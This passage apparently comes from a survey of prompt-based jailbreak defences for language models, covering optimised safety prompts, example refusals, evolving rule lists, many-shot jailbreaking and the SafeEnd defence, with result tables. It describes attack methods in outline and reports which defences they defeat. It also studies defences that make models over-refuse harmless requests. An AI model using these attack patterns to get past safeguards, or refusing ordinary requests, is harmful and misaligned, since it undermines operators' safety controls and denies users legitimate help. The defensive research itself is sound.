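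The patches are readable, but it isn't clear from reading them why they work. The one for Llama-2 reads "Kindly furnish a thorough response to the former user's question", which has no obvious connection with safety. The one for Mistral tells the model to begin with "I'm sorry" if the query concerns "defective components". Xiong and colleagues regard both as relevant to safety, but a developer probably couldn't predict their effects from the wording. For example, a pharmacy bot with the Mistral patch might refuse to help a customer with a faulty inhaler.

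The results also depend partly on luck in the starting sentence. The main results for Llama-2 come from the best of three starting sentences. With the patch from that sentence, the model's answers to ordinary questions beat a reference model's 83.0% of the time, slightly more often than with no defence. With the patches from the other two, they won 74.6% and 70.7% of the time.

Patches also worked better after the user's message than before it, especially against an adaptive token-string attack, which succeeded on average 15% of the time with the patch after the message and 57% with the patch before it. Xie and colleagues had found the opposite for handwritten reminders on ChatGPT, so the best position probably depends on the model and the text.

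DRO is based on a study of how ordinary safety prompts work inside eight open models. Zheng and colleagues found that the models' internal states already separated harmful questions from harmless ones without a safety prompt. Adding one moved the states for both kinds of question in a direction associated with refusal, but did not noticeably sharpen the separation. These findings fit the idea that an instruction draws on what a model has already learned, and the shift explains why safety prompts make models refuse some harmless questions.

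DRO therefore trains the vectors to push harmful questions towards refusal and harmless ones away from it. With no safety prompt, the eight models complied with an average of 49.4% of harmful requests from one collection. Llama 2's official safety prompt reduced this to 10.3%, and DRO's version reduced it to 1.4%. The models also refused fewer ordinary harmless questions with DRO's version, 2.0% compared with 7.1% with the official prompt.

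Zheng and colleagues tried to turn the improved vectors back into words that a developer could send through an API, by finding the nearest token to each vector. In 18 of 24 cases they got exactly the prompt they had started with, and the other six differed only slightly. The improvement came from small numerical shifts that ordinary text could not reproduce.

### What a surrogate means for black-box use

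To protect a commercial model with RPO or PAT, a developer has to run the search on an open model, called a surrogate, and copy the resulting string into the API call. Mo and colleagues call this their black-box setting. The term is accurate for the commercial model, but the search requires full access to the surrogate and the hardware to run it. The developer then has to test whether the string works on the commercial model.

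In the researchers' own test, a defensive string made on two Vicuna models cut the average ASR over five attacks from 42.2% to 2.6% on GPT-3.5 and from 15.2% to 0.8% on GPT-4. But the attack that succeeded most often on GPT-3.5 without the defence, at 92%, used token strings that the researchers had made on the same two Vicuna models, so the defence had trained against very similar attacks. PAT also cut the success rate of fluent rewrites by another language model from 63% to 5% on GPT-3.5, which this similarity cannot explain.

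Vicuna's training on ChatGPT conversations may have made it an unusually good surrogate for OpenAI's models of the time. In tests on open models, Mo and colleagues found that PAT worked best when the surrogate and the protected model were the same, which a developer can't arrange for a model behind an API. PAT's success on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also doesn't show that its strings would help a current model.

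### Searching with words alone

A language model can also do the searching. It reads the attacks that succeeded, explains what went wrong and rewrites the defensive prompt. This method needs only text, so it can work entirely through an API.

In 2023, Xie and colleagues extended Self-Reminder with an automated search for better wording. They explained jailbreaks and self-reminders to ChatGPT and asked it to write five new reminders. Starting from these and the handwritten one, GPT-4 repeatedly analysed the failures as a "Reasoner" and revised the wording as a "Refiner", using feedback from 370 attacks kept separate from the test set. All the automatically written reminders reduced ChatGPT's attack success rate, and the optimised one worked best.

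*Defending Jailbreak Prompts via In-Context Adversarial Game* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2024) adds an attacker that also learns. The game starts with 80 public jailbreak prompts. In each round, an attack agent revises the prompts that failed, using lessons from those that succeeded. For each successful attack, a defence agent writes a similar but milder prompt that the model would refuse, and compares the two to work out what went wrong. It tests its explanation by adding it to the attack prompt and trying again. Explanations that lead to a refusal become rules in the system prompt. The defence agent also studies harmless prompts that the model wrongly refused.

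The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over ten kinds of attack. The fourth column gives the result when the defence agent learned only from the original jailbreaks, before the attack agent had revised any.

| Model | No defence | Self-Reminder | Rules from the original jailbreaks | Rules after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 40.7% | 23.1% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 75.6% | 64.5% | 57.3% | 58.5% |
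| Vicuna-7B | 64.5% | 55.2% | 55.7% | 50.6% |

The contest between the agents added little for GPT-3.5 and Mistral, where almost all of the improvement came from studying the original jailbreaks. Only Vicuna gained much from the later rounds. Zhou, Han and colleagues suggest that Mistral and Vicuna struggled to follow the more complex rules. GPT-3.5 followed them too readily, refusing 55.0% of a set of harmless prompts chosen to look suspicious under the final rules, up from 32.5% with no defence.

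Written rules can transfer between models without using a surrogate model's gradients. After five rounds, the average attack success rate on GPT-3.5 was 1.2% with rules developed on Llama 3 8B, close to the 0.7% with rules developed on GPT-3.5 itself. With rules developed on Vicuna, it was 12.1%. The researchers acknowledge that the method assumes a fairly static attacker, because the rules don't change after deployment.

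### Rules that grow after deployment

A more recent method, from Hu and Hooi's *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), starts with an empty list of rules and adds to it while the application is in use. When a message arrives, the model classifies the form of any attack, such as layered role-play, and the program retrieves up to two matching rules. In a second call, the model decides whether to answer or refuse, and in a third it writes the reply. The model then rates the reply for harm from 1 to 10. If the score is 7 or more and the message looked like an attack, the model writes a new rule that describes the form of the attack but not its topic, so that one rule can cover many harmful requests presented in the same way.

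Hu and Hooi tested four kinds of jailbreak, including role-play and requests disguised as code. On Gemini 3 Flash Preview, between 5.1% and 28.5% of attempts succeeded without the defence, and between 0.1% and 0.8% succeeded with it. The lowest figures are surprising because 0.1% of the collection's 520 requests is less than one success per run, yet the system adds a rule only after it has judged one of its own replies harmful. A different model did the final scoring and may have been more lenient. Each test also used only one kind of attack, which suits a system that learns by recognising repetition.

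The method needs about three calls per message and makes the user wait 43% longer. In Hu and Hooi's test on Qwen2.5-7B, over-refusal rose from 3.6% to 9.6%, although they state that it does not increase as the memory grows. They attribute the rise to the classifier, which mistook harmless phrases such as "kill a process" for attacks, rather than to the number of rules.

This defence can improve only after it fails to stop an attack. In the published procedure, the user still receives the reply that the system has judged harmful, although a developer could easily hold it back. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a similar system in which one agent screens the request and another checks the reply for harm. The system stores attacks that the first agent misses as examples for later use. Neither system can learn from a new kind of attack if the model judging the reply fails to recognise the harm.

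## How do a few example refusals change a model's answers?

A developer can show a model example refusals instead of instructing it to refuse. In-context learning usually teaches a model a task or a format. *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used it to teach refusal, in a method called In-Context Defense (ICD).

ICD takes four steps:

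1. The developer collects a few harmful requests.
2. The developer pairs each one with a reply that declines it.
3. The application puts these pairs ahead of the user's message, as if they were earlier turns of the conversation.
4. The model reads the pairs and the message together and answers the message.

The first two steps happen once, and the examples are then the same for every user. The pharmacy bot might have two examples: a request for a forged prescription and a request for help drugging someone, each followed by a short refusal.

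Unlike a safety instruction, example refusals don't state a rule, so the model has to infer which requests to decline. Two refusals could fit any of three rules: decline requests about crimes, decline requests about prescriptions, or decline everything. The rule the model follows depends on its training, and the developer can find out which one it is only by testing.

### A mixture of two behaviours

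Wei and colleagues explain ICD with a simplified mathematical model. They treat a language model as a mixture of two imaginary ones, a harmful one with weight λ and a safe one with weight 1 − λ:

*P*(text) = λ × *P*_harmful(text) + (1 − λ) × *P*_safe(text)

A refusal is more probable under the safe component than under the harmful one. By Bayes' rule, a refusal in the context therefore moves weight towards the safe component. Suppose that each example refusal is *e*^Δ times as probable under the safe component, so that Δ measures how much one example reveals. After *k* examples, the harmful component has a new weight λ′, and its odds are

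λ′ / (1 − λ′) = λ / (1 − λ) × *e*^(−*k*Δ)

Each example refusal subtracts Δ from the logarithm of the odds, and each example in which the assistant complies with a harmful request adds Δ.

A bound on the number of examples follows in two steps. The odds formula implies that λ′ is at most *e*^(−*k*Δ) / (1 − λ). A remaining harmful weight of λ′ can shift the probabilities of all possible answers by up to 2λ′ in total, because it raises some of them and lowers others. To keep that shift below a tolerance ε, it is enough to have

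*k* ≥ (1/Δ) × (ln 2 + ln(1/(1 − λ)) + ln(1/ε))

The same argument with the roles exchanged gives the number of harmful examples that would bring the model within ε of the harmful component:

*k* ≥ (1/Δ) × (ln 2 + ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε))

With Δ = 1, λ = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, the sum for safe examples is 0.69 + 0.01 + 3.00 = 3.70, so four are enough. For harmful examples the sum is about 8.3, so it takes nine. The difference comes from λ, because a model that starts out almost entirely safe needs a lot of evidence before it behaves harmfully.

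The bound is sufficient but not always necessary, so the theorem shouldn't be read as advice to use four examples. In this case the harmful component starts with a weight of 1%, which can shift the probabilities by at most 2 percentage points in total. That is within the 5% tolerance, so the exact calculation shows that no safe examples are needed, though nine harmful ones still are.

### Assumptions that may not hold

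The theorem assumes that the user's request does not change the weights. That is reasonable for a plainly worded harmful request, but jailbreaks are designed to change them. If a jailbreak raised the harmful weight from 0.01 to 0.9, two example refusals with Δ = 1 would lower it only to 0.55, and getting it below 0.05 would take six. The theorem is therefore most reliable for requests that trained models mostly refuse anyway.

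The theorem also assumes that each example adds as much evidence as the one before. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted a similar Bayesian model to how language models' behaviour changes with the number of examples, *N*. The evidence grew more slowly than *N*, in proportion to *N*^(1−α) for some positive α. If α were 0.5, a developer would need 16 examples to get the effect that the theorem predicts from four. Slower growth is plausible because a second refusal that resembles the first adds little information.

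The order of the examples makes no difference in the mixture model, because it multiplies the evidence from each one together. Dai and Patel (2026) found in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* that order does affect real models. They filled the context with 32 harmless and 32 harmful requests, all of which the assistant had answered, and then asked a new harmful question. Gemma-4-31B answered about 35 percentage points more of these questions when the harmful examples came last instead of first. The increase was about 19 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 13 for OLMo-3.1-32B, while GPT-OSS-20B refused nearly everything in any order. The examples in this study showed compliance, not refusal, but if the same holds for refusals, a developer should keep them close to the user's message.

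The least realistic simplification may be that there are only two behaviours. If that were true, an everyday question with a helpful answer would fit the harmful and safe components equally well, so it should have no effect on later refusals. Dai and Patel tested this by keeping the number of harmful examples fixed and adding harmless ones in front of them. In their fitted curves, adding 31 harmless examples roughly halved the odds that Gemma-4-31B or Llama-3.1-8B would comply with a harmful question. OLMo-3.1-32B showed no significant effect, and GPT-OSS-20B became very slightly more compliant.

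Dai and Patel suggest that harmless examples lead some models to act like a "helpful and harmless" assistant, which also refuses harmful requests. Training seems to determine whether this happens. Harmless examples made an early version of OLMo, trained only to imitate good answers, more likely to comply with harmful requests. The effect disappeared after the next stage, preference optimization, in which a model is trained on pairs of better and worse answers. The model had apparently learned to be cooperative in general before it learned, through preference optimization, to treat harmful requests separately.

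### What two examples achieved

Wei and colleagues tested ICD on several models, including Vicuna and GPT-4, and the table gives some of their results with two example refusals. ASR here is the share of harmful requests for which the attack worked. The last column shows the value of Δ that would produce each change if the mixture model were exactly right and the ASR were the harmful weight; these values are not from their study.

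| Attack | Model | ASR, no defence | ASR, two examples | Implied Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token strings made on another model | Vicuna | 60% | 4% | 1.8 |
| PAIR | Vicuna | 59% | 48% | 0.2 |
| PAIR | GPT-4 | 20% | 2% | 1.3 |
| Token strings optimised against the defence | Vicuna | 95% | 75% | 0.9 |

In PAIR, a second language model keeps rewriting the request in fluent prose until the target complies. PAIR and the transferred token strings succeeded about equally often on undefended Vicuna, but the same two examples almost eliminated one attack and barely affected the other. The implied values of Δ are rough, because an attack success rate (ASR) is an average over many requests, not a weight for any one of them. Still, an eightfold difference on one model is hard to reconcile with a fixed Δ for each example.

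One explanation is that the transferred strings are fragile. A search produced them for a different model and a context without the examples, so almost any extra text might have disrupted them. Repeating the test with two harmless exchanges of the same length would show how much of the fall from 60% to 4% was due to the refusals. The results on Vicuna also support this explanation, since three-quarters of attacks succeeded when the strings were optimised with the examples in place.

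PAIR's prompts are written in ordinary language, with no odd tokens to disrupt, so the model has to recognise that the request is harmful. The examples helped GPT-4 much more than Vicuna, dividing the odds of a successful attack by 12 on GPT-4 and by 1.6 on Vicuna. Self-Reminder had also helped GPT-4 more, though by a smaller margin. Example refusals, like safety instructions, appear to depend on what the model has already learned about harm.

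Both of those models are now obsolete, and the results on newer ones are less encouraging. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ICD and Self-Reminder on six open models from 2024. The researchers used the openly unsafe questions from the XSTest collection, without any jailbreak, and had GPT-4o-mini judge the answers. The table shows the share of questions each model failed to refuse. Gemma has no Self-Reminder result because it does not accept a system prompt.

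| Model | No defence | ICD | Self-Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 18.1% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11.1% | 12.5% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.5% | 6.5% | 3.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.0% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 31.5% | 26.0% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 15.0% | 15.6% | 18.5% |

ICD lowered the rate on three models and raised it on the other three, and the average barely changed, from 18.5% to 18.1%. Self-Reminder clearly helped Llama, but the average across the five models that could use it rose slightly, from 20.0% to 20.8%. Differences of a point or two may be chance, but Mistral's seven-point increase with ICD is less likely to be.

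Unlike the earlier attacks, these questions contained no jailbreak, so the models already refused most of them. The rest were presumably questions that a model treated as harmless or as possible to answer safely, and an example refusal about an unrelated crime would not change how the model treats them. ICD may therefore still help these models against jailbreaks, but the results show that adding refusals to the context is not always safe.

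### Examples alongside role and task prompts

Most applications already have a system prompt, so a developer also needs to know how the examples combine with it. Wang and colleagues found that their role and task prompts each improved safety on their own, then added three examples to each prompt. In one version, the examples were harmless exchanges, such as a question about the capital of France. In the other, the assistant refused harmful requests, such as one for help breaking into someone's account.

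They concluded that examples strengthen role prompts and weaken task prompts. The table shows by how many percentage points the share of safe answers changed when they added examples to each kind of prompt. They used the same jailbreaks and harmful instructions as in their test of the prompts alone. The last two rows are averages of the rows above them.

| Model | Role prompt + harmless examples | Role prompt + refusals | Task prompt + harmless examples | Task prompt + refusals |
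|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | +4.3 | +3.9 | −1.9 | −3.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | +1.0 | −1.9 | +4.7 | −10.7 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | −0.4 | +2.2 | −9.7 | +0.1 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | +0.6 | +4.5 | −21.2 | −13.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | −5.0 | −13.2 | −4.9 | −15.9 |
| Average without the reasoning mode | +1.4 | +2.2 | −7.0 | −6.9 |
| Average of all five | +0.1 | −0.9 | −6.6 | −8.7 |

Wang and colleagues report average changes of +2.0 and +2.2 points for role prompts, and of −6.6 and −8.7 for task prompts. The role-prompt averages leave out Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode, which the task-prompt averages include. The +2.0 can be reproduced only if Llama-2, which became slightly less safe, is also left out. When all five rows are counted, harmless examples made almost no difference to role prompts and example refusals made them slightly worse.

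The study also found no average gain for role prompts across four collections of requests. The share of safe answers fell by 0.6 points with harmless examples and by 0.9 with refusals. Without the reasoning mode, the result with harmless examples becomes a gain of about 0.8 points, which is too small to matter much. For task prompts, the average share over the same collections fell by 3.0 and 4.0 points, respectively.

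There is better evidence that examples can weaken a task prompt, although the effect varied greatly between models. In one of the worst cases, Qwen-7B-Chat gave safe answers to 79.0% of attacks with no defence, 96.5% with the task prompt, and 75.3% when harmless examples followed that prompt. Llama-2 was also less safe with this combination than with no defence. But harmless examples made the task prompt work better on Qwen3-8B.

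Wang and colleagues explain the pattern partly by attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. They argue that examples take some attention away from a task instruction, whereas a role benefits from coming first. But in their set-up both kinds of prompt came first, followed by the examples, so position cannot explain the difference. They also attribute the greater damage from refusals to length, but of the two sample exchanges they print, the harmless one is slightly longer. And in the four models without reasoning, harmless examples weakened the task prompt as much as refusals did on average.

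Only the role prompt ranked safety first, so a simpler possibility is that this ranking, not the role, kept working when other text came in between. The study also never tested the examples without a system prompt, so it doesn't show what they contribute by themselves.

Example refusals most clearly reduced safety in the reasoning mode, where they cut the share of safe answers to 77.6% with the role prompt and 61.5% with the task prompt. Both combinations were still safer than no defence, but each prompt was safer without the examples. It is unclear why. The examples contained answers without reasoning, which may not suit a model that reasons first, but nobody has tested that explanation here.

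### Choosing one example from a pool

In all of these studies people chose the examples by hand. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, tested candidates to find the single best example. The 220 candidates, 20 for each of 11 categories of harm, were refusals from five relatively safe models. They left out Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the safest model available, because most of its refusals were blocks with no explanation. Almost half of the candidates came from Claude 3 Haiku, which tended to explain at length why it was declining.

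The researchers tested each of 220 candidates by placing it before each of 99 attacks, then chose the one with the lowest attack success rate (ASR). This search takes 21,780 calls per model and uses only text prompts and responses, so a developer can run it directly on a commercial model.

Helm and colleagues ran the search on 23 models and then tried the examples it selected on other models, using 550 attacks. They wanted to know whether a developer could skip the search and reuse an example from a similar model. To measure similarity, they sent all the models the same requests, converted the answers into vectors that represent their meaning, and calculated the distance between one model's vectors and another's.

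An example taken from the most similar model cut the attack success rate by 32.7 points, compared with 28.6 for one taken from another model by the same provider. These figures are averages over 30 models, with answers scored by matching refusal words. When a judge model scored the same answers, the reductions were 22.1 and 21.2 points, so the advantage of finding a similar model shrank from about four points to about one.

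Selecting the example refusal carefully added little. An example optimised on another, randomly chosen model worked no better than a random candidate when measured by refusal-word matching, and the judge model's scores showed only a modest difference. Most of the benefit seems to come from including any substantial refusal in the context. One candidate, from the economic exploitation category, was the best choice for about 40% of the models tested. Using the best all-round example for every model would have worked about as well as matching each model to its nearest neighbour.

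The choice of example also depended little on the system prompt. In a second experiment, Helm and colleagues gave one small model, Gemma 3 4B, 100 system prompts of the kinds that businesses use. Changing the prompt alone moved the ASR between 22% and 80%. Yet when the researchers ran the search separately for 21 of these set-ups, it found the same example for ten of them. Borrowed examples beat random ones in 91% of the set-ups where they were tried. A developer with a limited budget may therefore gain more from testing a few system prompts than from testing hundreds of examples.

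Refusal-word matching is especially doubtful here, because a model may copy the wording of the example refusals and still comply. Dai and Patel showed that a model can copy the form of its examples without copying the decision in them. When every example showed compliance and began with "Answer:", Llama-3.1-8B still began 87% of its refusals with that word. Such copying may partly explain why the judge model found smaller reductions, though it also counted fewer successes before the defence.

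The selected examples also made the models refuse harmless requests. In a test of 100 such requests, the share answered fell from 73% to 41% when measured by refusal-word matching, and from 68% to 47% when scored by the judge model. The models refused about a quarter of these requests even without the defence, so they were probably not everyday questions. On attacks that the search had not used, harmful answers fell by almost exactly as much as answers to harmless requests.

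This result fits a mixture of complying and refusing components better than a mixture of harmful and safe ones. If the examples moved weight from a harmful component to a safe one, harmless requests would be unaffected, because a safe assistant answers them. On the complying/refusing reading, each example refusal makes every kind of refusal more likely, without making the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

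The search is part of the problem because it scored candidates only on attacks, so it did not penalise an example that made the model refuse everything. Defensive Prompt Patch also scored its candidates on harmless questions. The developer can also make the examples less ambiguous by including a question that the assistant answers, as Goal Prioritization does. The pharmacy bot's refusal to forge a prescription could be paired with a helpful reply about collecting one for a relative, which would show that not all questions about prescriptions are forbidden.

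## Do the defender's examples hold when the attacker supplies examples too?

Users can put examples in the context too. In many-shot jailbreaking, an attacker fills a long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful requests, then adds the request they want answered. The model tends to continue the pattern. Anil, Durmus and colleagues studied this attack in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), after context windows had grown within a year from about 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million. The attack relies on the same in-context learning as example refusals, so a developer's two refusals may have to compete with hundreds of examples of compliance.

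### How the attack grows

On Claude 2.0, a model from 2023, five examples from the attacker had no effect and 256 worked consistently. The success rate for harmful requests was still rising when the prompts reached almost 70,000 tokens. On 200 requests from HarmBench, 128 examples gave an attack success rate of 31%, against 2% for PAIR, the most successful of the earlier attacks that Anil and colleagues compared.

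The growth follows a power law:

−log *P* = *C* × *n*^(−α) + *K*

*P* is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer after *n* examples. *C* reflects how unlikely that answer is at the start, α reflects how fast the examples take effect, and *K* is the limit that the curve approaches. If *K* is 0, α is 0.5 and *P* is 1% after eight examples, then *P* is 10% after 32 examples and 32% after 128.

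Safety training raised *C* but left α almost unchanged, even when it included many-shot attacks. In the illustration, doubling *C* would force the attacker to use four times as many examples, which is still possible if the context window is long enough. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, got a better result with Llama-3.1-8B. Their training flattened the curve and almost eliminated successful attacks at the greatest length they tested, usually 48 examples. They trained on attacks with up to 65 examples, compared with ten in the earlier study, which may explain the difference. This remedy is available to a provider but not to a developer who uses the model through an API.

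Larger models learned faster from the harmful examples, as they do from examples in general. The examples didn't have to match the topic of the final request, as long as they covered a wide range of other topics. Adding another kind of jailbreak to each example could reduce the number of examples needed.

Xhonneux (2024), in *In-Context Learning, Can It Break Safety?*, found that harmful examples worked on Vicuna-7B and Starling-7B but failed on the Llama models tested. The examples made a harmful answer more likely on the Llama models too, but the probability levelled off while it was still low.

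A visitor to the pharmacy bot has less freedom than these researchers had, because the application assigns the roles and the visitor has to type the whole fake dialogue into a user message with made-up speaker labels. It is unclear how much this restriction protects the bot. Changing the labels did not slow the attack on Claude 2.0 and may have made it more effective. On Llama-3.1-8B, made-up labels weakened the attack, and in three of four test sets they stopped the longest attacks. An application should therefore remove any genuine role markers from what users type.

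A business using the API can also limit how much visitors type. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), the company's summary of its research, calls a shorter context window the simplest way to prevent the attack completely, but rejects it because users would lose the benefits of long inputs. A bot that answers questions about opening hours would lose very little. The limit has to cover the whole conversation, since a visitor could otherwise paste in a few examples at a time.

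### Twenty refusals and a warning

Anil and colleagues tried two prompt-based defences on Claude 2.0. For In-Context Defense (ICD), they placed 20 harmful questions before the attack, each followed by a refusal that Claude 2.0 had generated. Their second defence, Cautionary Warning Defense, closely resembles Self-Reminder. In a paragraph before the user's message, they warned the model that the question might be a trick, asked it to consider the question's intent and allowed it to refuse. In a sentence after the message, they told the model to reply only if doing so "does not conflict with your principles".

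Against attacks with 205 examples, the 20 example refusals cut the attack success rate from 61% to 54%, and the warning cut it to 2%. The pattern was similar for shorter attacks.

The attacker's examples outnumbered the refusals ten to one. The researchers acknowledge that more refusals might have worked, but consider it impractical to keep adjusting a defence to the size of the attack. A warning doesn't have to match the number of attacker's examples, because it tells the model how to treat all of them. However, the two defences also differed in position, with all the refusals before the attack and part of the warning after it. The researchers didn't test a warning placed only before the attack or refusals placed only after it.

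The 2% comes from one obsolete model and a classifier that detected refusals. The researchers also didn't measure how often the warning made Claude refuse harmless questions, and Anthropic was still studying that kind of trade-off when it announced the result. Self-Reminder did much worse in Xie and colleagues' privacy test on ChatGPT, where most multi-step attacks with a forged agreement still succeeded. Success against hundreds of harmful examples on one model evidently doesn't guarantee that a warning will stop a short forged conversation on another.

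### Two safe examples against ten harmful ones

*Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, the paper that introduced ICD, includes a smaller contest on Vicuna. Wei and colleagues kept two example refusals in the context and increased the number of harmful examples. Their mixture model, in which each example moves the log-odds of harmful behaviour by a fixed amount Δ, gives a prediction to compare with the results. With *s* safe and *h* harmful examples,

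odds of harmful behaviour = λ / (1 − λ) × *e*^((*h* − *s*)Δ)

where λ is the weight of the harmful component before any examples. The predictions in the table assume that Δ = 1 and λ = 0.01.

| Safe examples | Harmful examples | Predicted harmful behaviour | Measured ASR on Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.4% | 1% |
| 2 | 5 | 17% | 36% |
| 2 | 10 | 97% | 56% |

The model correctly predicts that two refusals are plenty against one harmful example and far too few against ten. But the measured attack success rate (ASR) rises earlier than predicted and then flattens. In log-odds, it rises by about 1.0 per added example between one and five harmful examples, as the model assumes, but by only 0.16 per added example between five and ten. The first figure is rough, because small errors in a rate near zero change the log-odds a lot. If the ASR with one harmful example had been 2%, the first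 figure would be 0.8, which is still far above 0.16.

Averaging may partly explain the gradual rise. Vicuna might answer some requests after three harmful examples and refuse others even after ten, so the average answer rate across all requests would rise more gradually than the rate for any one request.

Another possible explanation is that the attack's success rate has a ceiling. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) developed a close variant of the mixture model. In their version, even a language model that has switched entirely to the harmful component gives the expected harmful answer only some of the time. With a ceiling of 56%, a Δ of 1.15 and a λ of 0.054, this kind of calculation reproduces all three Vicuna results. That is weak support, since three adjustable numbers can fit almost any three measurements.

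Arora and colleagues have better evidence from other experiments. On small models trained on artificial data, they fitted their law to the first 5% of each learning curve, and it predicted the rest with less error than a power law did. They then compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training that turned it into a chat assistant. Training had lowered the starting probability of harmful behaviour, but examples could bring the behaviour back as readily as before. In the mixture model's terms, training reduces λ but does not change Δ. With Δ = 1, an attacker would need only about five more examples to offset a reduction in λ from 10% to 0.1%.

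This arithmetic assumes that every example counts equally, wherever it appears in the prompt. Under that assumption, an attacker with room for enough examples always defeats a defender with a fixed number of refusals.

### One refusal after the query

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) challenge that assumption in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* with a defence called SafeEnd. It adds a single exchange after the user's query, in which a user asks how to bypass system security checks and an assistant declines in two short sentences. The exchange is the same for every model and attack.

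The idea comes from a theory that treats context as implicit fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning changes a model's weights in small steps, each of which makes an example answer more probable. Chen and colleagues argue that reading examples has much the same effect for the duration of one reply: the context alters a layer's output as if someone had slightly changed its weights. To a first approximation, *N* harmful examples shift the internal representation *Z* of a query *x* by

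Δ*Z*(*x*) ≈ −(η/*N*) × Σ ∇*Z*(*x*) ∇*L*ᵢ

*L*ᵢ is the training loss on example *i*, which is low when the model assigns the harmful answer a high probability, and η is the step size. The gradient ∇*L*ᵢ gives the change in weights from training on that example, and ∇*Z*(*x*) converts that change into a shift in the query's representation. An example refusal should then shift the representation back.

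As evidence, the researchers tracked how Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B represented one harmful query as the number of harmful examples in the prompt rose to 16. The representation moved steadily from the region that harmful prompts usually occupy towards the region of harmless ones. Agarwal (2024) found in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* that many examples in a prompt can work about as well as supervised fine-tuning, which also supports the comparison with training. However, a mixture model would also predict a steady drift, so the drift does not favour the fine-tuning theory over it.

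The formula doesn't account for the two most important facts here, that the number of examples and their order both matter. Because it divides by *N*, 32 similar examples would move the query no further than one, unless η also grew. Because it adds up the examples, their order makes no difference. Chen and colleagues also describe the refusal as shifting the representation of the query, but in models like these each token can draw only on the tokens before it. Text placed after the query therefore can't change how the model represents the query, though it can affect what comes later, including the reply.

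They propose that one refusal could outweigh dozens of harmful examples because safety training has concentrated refusals in a small region. A single refusal would then produce a large, focused step, while the harmful examples would produce weak, scattered ones. They report no measurements of either kind of step.

### Results against many-shot and multi-turn attacks

The reported results are striking, whether or not the theory holds. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench without a defence and with SafeEnd, measured with LlamaGuard-3, a classifier trained to detect unsafe answers. Crescendo and X-Teaming are multi-turn attacks. Crescendo starts with harmless questions and escalates gradually, while X-Teaming uses cooperating AI agents to steer the conversation.

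| Model | Many-shot | Crescendo | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% → 4.2% | 77.0% → 0% | 60.0% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% → 3.5% | 48.8% → 0% | 42.0% → 0% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% → 4.5% | 46.0% → 0% | 89.3% → 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% → 4.2% | 57.0% → 0% | 36.4% → 0% |

Even without a defence, the two commercial models both resisted many-shot jailbreaking alone about 90% of the time. The multi-turn attacks were a much bigger threat to them, and Chen and colleagues report that SafeEnd stopped every one. With SafeEnd, no multi-turn attack succeeded on AdvBench, a second collection of harmful requests, against any of the four models. These included GPT-4o, against which Crescendo had succeeded every time without the defence.

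The theory does not easily explain sixteen zeros in a row. SafeEnd is meant to cancel the effect of harmful examples, yet it did better against conversations with few or none. The remaining many-shot success rates are also odd, because they lie between 3.5% and 4.5% on all four models even though the undefended rates differ by a factor of six.

### Why the position matters

Chen and colleagues moved the same exchange to other places in the prompt and repeated two of the attacks on Llama-3.1-8B. The last column uses the many-shot results to show how much the one refusal changed the log-odds.

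| Position of the refusal | Many-shot ASR | Crescendo ASR | Change in log-odds, many-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 77.0% | – |
| Start of the context | 58.0% | 71.5% | −0.2 |
| Middle of the attack | 42.5% | 55.8% | −0.9 |
| After the query | 4.2% | 0% | −3.7 |

The refusal had about 16 times as much effect when placed after the query as at the start. A model that ignores order, such as the mixture model, can't produce that difference with any value of Δ.

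In the SafeEnd test, the refusal worked better in the middle of the prompt than at the start, and its effect grew the closer it was to the reply. This also conflicts with Wang and colleagues' argument that the first tokens in a prompt have an advantage, because every later token can attend to them and their influence builds up from layer to layer. The result doesn't fit the research they cite either, in which models used information at the start and end of a long context better than information in the middle.

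Other experiments support this. Dai and Patel found that harmful examples did more damage when they came last, and Xiong and colleagues' optimised patches worked better after the user's message. The results for ICD are also consistent with this, since its refusals come first and had little effect on long attacks. Wei and colleagues had themselves suggested placing safe examples after the conversation. The main exception is Xie and colleagues' handwritten reminder for ChatGPT, which helped more before the message than after it.

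A preference for recent text may not be the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues didn't test a refusal placed between the harmful examples and the user's query, which would put it near the end of the prompt but keep the query last. If the refusal worked nearly as well there, recency would be the likely cause. Otherwise, the effect would depend on the refusal coming between the query and the reply, which raises the question of what the model is replying to.

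### Which request does the model answer?

A chat normally ends with an unanswered user message, but the SafeEnd sequence ends with a refusal. Chen and colleagues specify the order of the pieces but not how they divided them into messages, and that division could strongly affect the result.

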